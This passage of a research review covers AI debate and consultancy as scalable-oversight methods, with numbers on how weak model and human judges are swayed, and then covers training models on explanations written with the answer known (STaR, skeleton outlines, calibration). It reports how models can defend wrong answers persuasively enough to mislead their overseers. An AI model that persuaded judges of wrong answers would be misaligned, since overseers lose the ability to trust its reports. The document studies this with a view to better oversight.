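An explanation counts as evidence only if wrong options are harder to defend, and verified quotations help with this. Debate loses much of its advantage when no text is hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covers tasks in which the judge sees the same question as the debaters. On these tasks, weak models judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy, but only about as accurately as when they answered directly. In a variant where the stronger model chose which answer to defend, consultancy was slightly better than debate if the model chose correctly and much worse if it didn't. Short debates also didn't make judges more accurate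 on reading questions in experiments from 2022, where judges had limited access to the text.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about obscure developments in science and technology, again without a hidden text. People chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

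The increase after debate is statistically significant, but the group began below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made people doubt their first choice and guess, accuracy would still have risen by about nine points. Judging by the percentages, the groups seem to have had 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the final gap between debate and consultancy could be due to chance, as could the gap between 57.6% and guessing. The result is encouraging for debate but doesn't establish that people ended up knowing much about which answers were right.

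Among model judges, the effect of debate depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already got most answers right, so there were more right answers that an argument for the wrong statement could overturn than wrong answers that debate could correct. On controversial factual claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found debate better than consultancy for every type of judge, human or model. But consultancy can leave judges worse off than no arguments at all, so this result doesn't show that debate is better than no arguments.

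### Arguments for both answers from a model people trust

Users of real systems have reason to expect the model to be right more often than wrong, but judges in most of these experiments did not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time, then gave each of them four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model before giving a final answer, and half first read its arguments for both options.

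Final accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so both groups would have done at least as well by always copying its answers.

People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. In signal-detection terms, this looks like a stricter criterion for accepting the model's answer. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would also improve discrimination, by widening the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but they found no significant evidence of this. The people who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 compared with 0.329), meaning the probabilities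 they gave were further from the truth.

Opposing explanations clearly helped when the arguers had evidence that the judge lacked and couldn't easily misquote it. When the judge could only weigh one fluent argument against another, opposing explanations mostly made the judge defer less to the model. That is useful if the model is often wrong, but it can lower accuracy if the model is usually right.

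### People who see only the model's side

Most users see one answer with one explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also saw its explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

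People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Persuasive language didn't increase agreement further, as with Cai and colleagues' judges, and the extremely persuasive explanations seem to have deterred some people. Accuracy didn't change, and a follow-up analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

Kim and colleagues also tested clickable sources as a way to support an answer. They showed 308 people ChatGPT's right and wrong answers to the 12 factual questions, with or without the explanations they had collected and with or without three sources. They deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The d′ and c values in the last two columns are only a rough guide because they are calculated from the experiment's averages.

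| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the model's answers, and their accuracy when the model was wrong fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. Although people clicked on sources only about 28% of the time, sources did more than explanations to help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and barely changed how willing they were to accept an answer. Adding an explanation to the sources again made people more willing to accept answers.

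Three of the 12 defences of wrong answers contained a contradiction, like the one with the population figures for Brazil, and people relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways. But when a user asks a model to defend a wrong answer, the explanation may sometimes contain evidence against it.

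## Training models on explanations of known answers

When an answer comes from a reliable answer key, its explanation can serve as training text rather than as an argument that the answer is right. Answer keys are common, but few include the reasoning behind each answer, so researchers have models write the missing explanations and then train models on them.

### STaR: explaining the failures

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the best-known version of this method, the Self-Taught Reasoner. They used GPT-J, an early language model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated five steps:

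1. The model sees a few worked examples and attempts each training question, reasoning before it answers.
2. The researchers keep the explanations that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they mark the correct option in the prompt and have the model explain again.
4. They keep the new explanation if it ends in the correct answer, and delete the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
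5. They fine-tune the original model (train it further) on both sets of explanations, and use the result for the next round.

In one worked example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is labeled "(CORRECT)". The explanation is that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense. Without the third and fourth steps, the model would train only on questions it could already answer and would eventually stop improving.

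The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on the GSM8K arithmetic problems.

| What GPT-J trained on | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Answers without explanations | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| Explanations from successful attempts | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| The same, plus explanations of given answers | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Adding explanations of given answers for the questions the model had failed raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points, or about 45 of 1,221 questions. That gain is barely significant on an unpaired test, and Zelikman and colleagues reported the best score from each run, which makes small differences less reliable. These explanations made up only about a tenth of the final training set. On GSM8K they covered about 37 problems, and the run that included them lasted ten rounds longer than the run without them, so the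 0.6-point gain there is very weak evidence that the explanations helped.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the experiments described earlier, the slightly larger Mistral-7B came close to the best CommonsenseQA score without this training.

Checking the final answer is a weak filter for explanations on multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among five options passes 20% of the time, and a model with the answer in its prompt can pass whatever reasons it gives. GPT-J sometimes gave circular explanations, stating that the answer must have a certain property, that an option has it, and that the option is therefore correct.

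The filter worked better on addition problems, where GPT-J had to write out every column and a wrong digit usually led to a wrong sum. One round of training with hints raised its accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling the model's attempts more randomly, instead of giving it hints, to get more correct answers. The resulting models did worse than models trained with neither method, because more of the correct answers came with bad reasoning.

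### The trained model has no hint

A model given the answer as a hint writes its explanation from both the question and the answer, p(E|Q,A), even if the hint is later deleted from the training text. After training, it must write from the question alone, p(E|Q). Explanations from attempts that reached the correct answer without a hint avoid this mismatch, because researchers use the answer key only to select them after the model has written them.

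Suppose a model is told that Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet and is asked to explain why. It might write, "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours, so it has the shortest day." This is true, but a model trained on such explanations learns to name its answer before comparing the planets. An explanation that lists the length of each planet's day is better training text, because a model can start writing it without knowing the answer.

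Zelikman and colleagues write a model's chance of giving the correct answer as a sum over all the explanations it might produce:

p(A|Q) = sum over E of p(E|Q) × p(A|Q,E)

An explanation adds much to this sum only if the model is likely to write it and likely to answer correctly after it. An explanation written by a model that has seen the answer will easily lead to that answer, but the model may be unlikely to write it from the question alone. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that p(E|Q,A), the distribution of explanations given both question and answer, may still be a better source of useful explanations, since a model that can't solve a question will rarely find one without seeing the answer.

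### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They use "reverse chain-of-thought generation" to mean writing the reasoning that leads from a question to a known answer. Their questions were chat requests, and the answers were full replies instead of multiple-choice letters. They used three measures of how much an explanation depends on the answer.

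The lexical measure is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the explanation. It leaves out common words and words from the question, and gives rarer words more weight:

lexical = weight of answer words found in the explanation / weight of all answer words

Suppose the answer contributes four words of equal weight: "Jupiter", "rotates", "ten" and "hours". An explanation containing only "Jupiter" and "hours" scores 2/4, or 0.5.

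The trajectory measure is how much seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next token of the explanation. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero when the model is sure of the next token and higher when its probabilities are spread out:

trajectory = average over tokens of (entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer)

Suppose one token in a ten-token explanation names a planet. Without the answer, the model gives each of four planets a 25% chance, which is an entropy of 2 bits. With the answer, it gives one planet a 100% chance, so the entropy is zero. If the answer doesn't change the entropy of the other nine tokens, the score is 2/10, or 0.2 bits. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the difference in entropy at five points in each explanation.

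The probabilistic measure is how much the explanation reduces the surprise of the answer, where surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability:

probabilistic = (surprise without the explanation − surprise with it) / surprise without the explanation

If the explanation raises the answer's probability from 25% to 50%, the surprise falls from 2 bits to 1, so the score is 0.5. For long answers, the researchers average the surprise over the tokens. They count negative scores as zero.

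A high probabilistic score isn't necessarily bad, because sound reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict. The measure can't distinguish an explanation that derives the answer from one that simply reveals it, so it is most useful for comparing explanations written with the answer to those written without it.

### Why hiding the answer can backfire

Peng and colleagues tested the obvious fix of telling the model not to give the answer away. One prompt told it to reason step by step but "not reveal the answer until the end", and a stronger version included threats. They compared both with a plain prompt and with their own method, which has the model write an outline first. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote the explanations, and the researchers scored 5,000 per method. On the scale below, explanations written without the answer score roughly zero, and 50 is the median of the four methods.

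| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the word overlap but raised the trajectory score by about five points. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then think of it more. They hypothesize that the model has to keep track of the answer while writing in order to avoid revealing it, and they leave tests of the model's internal activations to future work.

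A simpler possible explanation is that avoiding the answer's name reduces word overlap, but the choice of words still depends on the answer, perhaps even more than before. For example, a model that must argue for Jupiter without naming it might write "the largest of the four". The word "largest" would be hard to guess for someone who doesn't know the answer, but someone who does could predict it.

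The increase may not generalize. When Peng and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the trajectory score rose by only about one point. The lexical scores were identical to those in the first test, so the larger model probably re-scored the same explanations. In an appendix, two other baselines that appear to be suppression prompts had slightly lower trajectory scores than the plain prompt, although their explanations revealed more about the answer.

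The researchers earlier used a measure based on how uncertainty varied during an explanation. They dropped it because it was sensitive to length and didn't compare explanations written with and without the answer. A rerun with that measure did not clearly support the claim that hiding the answer backfires. The safer conclusion is that these instructions mostly change the wording and do little to reduce dependence on the answer.

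### Writing a skeleton first

In Peng and colleagues' alternative, the model first writes a skeleton, an outline of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has a label, such as "plan", "retrieve", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description that leaves out the result, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full explanation from the skeleton.

For the planet question, the skeleton might be to find the property that determines the length of a day, recall it for each planet, compare the values and check the units. A model could follow this plan without knowing that the answer is Jupiter. But the model still sees the answer both when it writes the skeleton and when it writes the full explanation. The researchers prove a limit on how much information about the answer can pass through the skeleton, but not on how much can enter at the second stage.

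The researchers also trained Qwen3-235B to write skeleton-based explanations more reliably than prompting alone allowed. They used explanations from each method to fine-tune smaller models on 100,000 chat requests. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Explanations used in training | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench 3 | IFEval | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | – | – | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
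| Plain prompt | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton by prompt | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton from the trained writer | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The first four benchmarks test open-ended requests, emotional understanding, following exact instructions and conversations over several turns. On these, explanations from the trained skeleton writer gave the best results for all four fine-tuned models, which ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Hiding the answer often helped a little, but it lowered scores on multi-turn conversations for all four models.

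GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, is the only multiple-choice test here. Qwen3-8B scored 7.1 points higher after fine-tuning on the trained skeleton writer's explanations than on the plain prompt's, a difference of about 14 of 198 questions that chance alone could account for. Its higher score was still below its score before fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B scored 64.1% before fine-tuning, 60.6% after fine-tuning on plain explanations and 65.2% after fine-tuning on the trained writer's, so the best result was a gain of about two questions.

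The fall in scores on AIME, a set of 30 competition maths problems, is too large to be chance. Peng and colleagues attribute it partly to the lack of similar maths in the training data and partly to explanations written with the answer given. Separating these causes would require fine-tuning on the same requests with explanations written without the answer, then testing on AIME.

On ArenaHard, which tests open-ended requests, models trained on 16,000 examples scored 45.2 when the explanations were written without the answer and 44.0 when they were plain explanations of the given answer. When another model, Kimi2.5, wrote the explanations and judged the results, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the answer therefore lowered the score by only 1.2 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

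Skeleton-based explanations from the trained writer scored 55.1 and 44.0 in these tests, well above those written without any answer. Lower dependence on the answer can't explain all of that gain. Planning the steps may itself help, and so may having a polished reply to work from.

### When the explanation cites the hint

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, used a version of STaR as part of training a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model to label security alerts as malicious or benign. When they gave the model the correct label and asked for reasons, it often wrote something like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". This accurately explains why the model chose the label, but it is useless for training a model that won't be given the label.

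They then changed the prompt to forbid phrases such as "we are told" and to ask for an analysis written as if the model had worked out the label itself. For each failed alert, they generated three explanations and had a larger Nemotron model rate how genuine they seemed from 1 to 5. They kept those that scored at least 3, a score that required specific details from several parts of the alert.

This filter removes explanations that openly cite the hint, but it can't show whether the evidence would have led the model to the label. The researchers could check this by having the model explain the wrong label for the same alerts, but they don't report doing so. If as many of those explanations passed, the filter would be selecting explanations by their style. The test would be useful because, as the last section described, wrong options can be defended convincingly.

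*See, Think, Learn* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2025) gives an example in which marking the correct answer made a model's reasoning worse. The small vision model LLaVA-v1.5-7B had to choose which animal was camouflaged for a sandy desert, the lizard in figure A or the polar bear in figure B. Without the answer marked, it correctly described the lizard as suited to sand and the bear to snow, but chose B. With A marked as correct, it chose A but wrote that the polar bear was suited to sand.

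The model had apparently mixed up the figures. STaR would discard the model's first explanation, which had the biology right, and train on the second, which had it wrong.

### Using answers without giving them away

Hints can be worth using despite such mistakes. When Sharma and colleagues trained LLaVA only on explanations from its successful attempts, it scored 59.6% on questions about everyday situations and 46.4% on questions about language. With STaR, which adds explanations of given answers, it scored 65.0% and 48.8%. Some of that gain may come from more training examples, since STaR also covers questions the model got wrong.

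The paper's own method keeps only the successful attempts and has the model describe the image before reasoning. It then gives the model the correct answer and asks why each of the other options is wrong. The training text therefore compares the options, which a defence of one option may not do. LLaVA averaged 54.3% across four subjects with this method and 52.4% with STaR. (The paper gives STaR's average as 51.2%, but its four scores average 52.4%.) STaR did better on natural science, scoring 53.9% compared with 50.5%.

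An explanation that covers the wrong options still depends on the answer, because the prompt contains it. One explanation that Sharma and colleagues print begins "The correct answer is (a)", which the trained model will have to work out.

Another approach uses the answer key only to check and arrange what the model writes. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 attempts per question and had the model judge whether each was right. They kept the judgments that agreed with the answer key and joined several attempts into one text, often with failed attempts first and always with a correct one at the end. The resulting explanations include mistakes and recoveries, which are unlikely to appear when a model explains an answer it was given.

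Models were trained on this text before reinforcement learning, in which a model tries questions and receives a reward for correct answers. Training used number puzzles with three inputs. On harder versions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25.1% with this preparation, 15.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 9.7% with STaR before reinforcement learning. On CommonsenseQA, which was not part of the training, both kinds of preparation did slightly worse than reinforcement learning alone (60.8% and 60.5%, compared with 62.6%).

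Sprague and colleagues describe their version of STaR as using only successful attempts, so its poor results here aren't evidence against hints. In a separate experiment with harder questions, they added prompts that hinted at the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 56.7% on GPQA with 1,000 training examples, compared with 53.8% for reinforcement learning alone. They don't report the effect of the hints separately.

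Reinforcement learning can also use the answer key without any written explanations to copy. The model reasons from the question alone, so its training matches its later use. Khanna and colleagues' results allow a comparison on 42,686 test alerts:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Improved prompt only | 66.1% |
| Plus self-training with explanations of given labels | 76.0% |
| Plus reinforcement learning instead | 81.7% |
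| Plus both | 82.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone brought the larger gain, and self-training added less than a point. Doing both raised the share of malicious alerts identified with high confidence from 44.8% to 53.0%, so self-training was still useful. However, self-training also included successful attempts, and the researchers didn't test it without the explanations of given labels.

In some forms of self-distillation, a second copy of the model has the answer in its prompt. The first copy writes an explanation from the question alone, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the second copy. Sampling the explanation from p(E|Q) removes part of the mismatch, but the probabilities the first copy learns from still depend on the answer.

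Suppose the first copy has written "The planet with the shortest day is". The second copy will put nearly all its probability on "Jupiter", even if the reasoning so far doesn't support that answer. Training on that token teaches the fact but not how to work it out. Training should be more useful where knowing the answer helps the second copy choose a sensible next step, such as comparing rotation periods. Peng and colleagues' trajectory measure could help find the tokens where the two copies differ most, though a large difference could come from either useful guidance or a leaked answer.

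### The effect on calibration

Training only on explanations that reach the correct answer could make a model overconfident, because it never sees reasoning that fails. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, tested this by training six models with STaR on maths problems without answer options. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

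| Model | ECE before → after STaR | AUROC before → after STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.841 → 0.838 | 52.5 → 49.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.376 → 0.382 | 55.5 → 56.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 → 0.494 | 54.4 → 57.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.101 → 0.124 | 40.8 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 → 0.273 | 67.6 → 76.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 → 0.179 | 72.7 → 71.0 |

Yeom and colleagues describe a substantial loss of calibration, but ECE rose by a large amount only for Qwen3 4B, whose AUROC improved. ECE changed little for the other five models. Like Sprague and colleagues, they describe STaR as training only on successful attempts, so these results don't show whether explanations of given answers make calibration worse.

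Khanna and colleagues' classifier was also overconfident in its labels because, as with the chat models that Fu and colleagues tested, its reasoning already contained a verdict. Its overconfidence therefore isn't evidence that training on explanations of given answers is harmful. To get a usable confidence score, Khanna and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance that the label was correct, given the alert, the reasoning and the label.

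Yeom and colleagues address this by keeping the failed attempts and training the model to label each attempt as correct or incorrect, while still training it to reason only from the successful ones. Compared with STaR, this lowered Qwen3 4B's calibration error from 0.273 to 0.137 and raised its AUROC from 76.5 to 83.5, with almost the same accuracy. On the smallest Qwen model, however, calibration error rose to 0.297.
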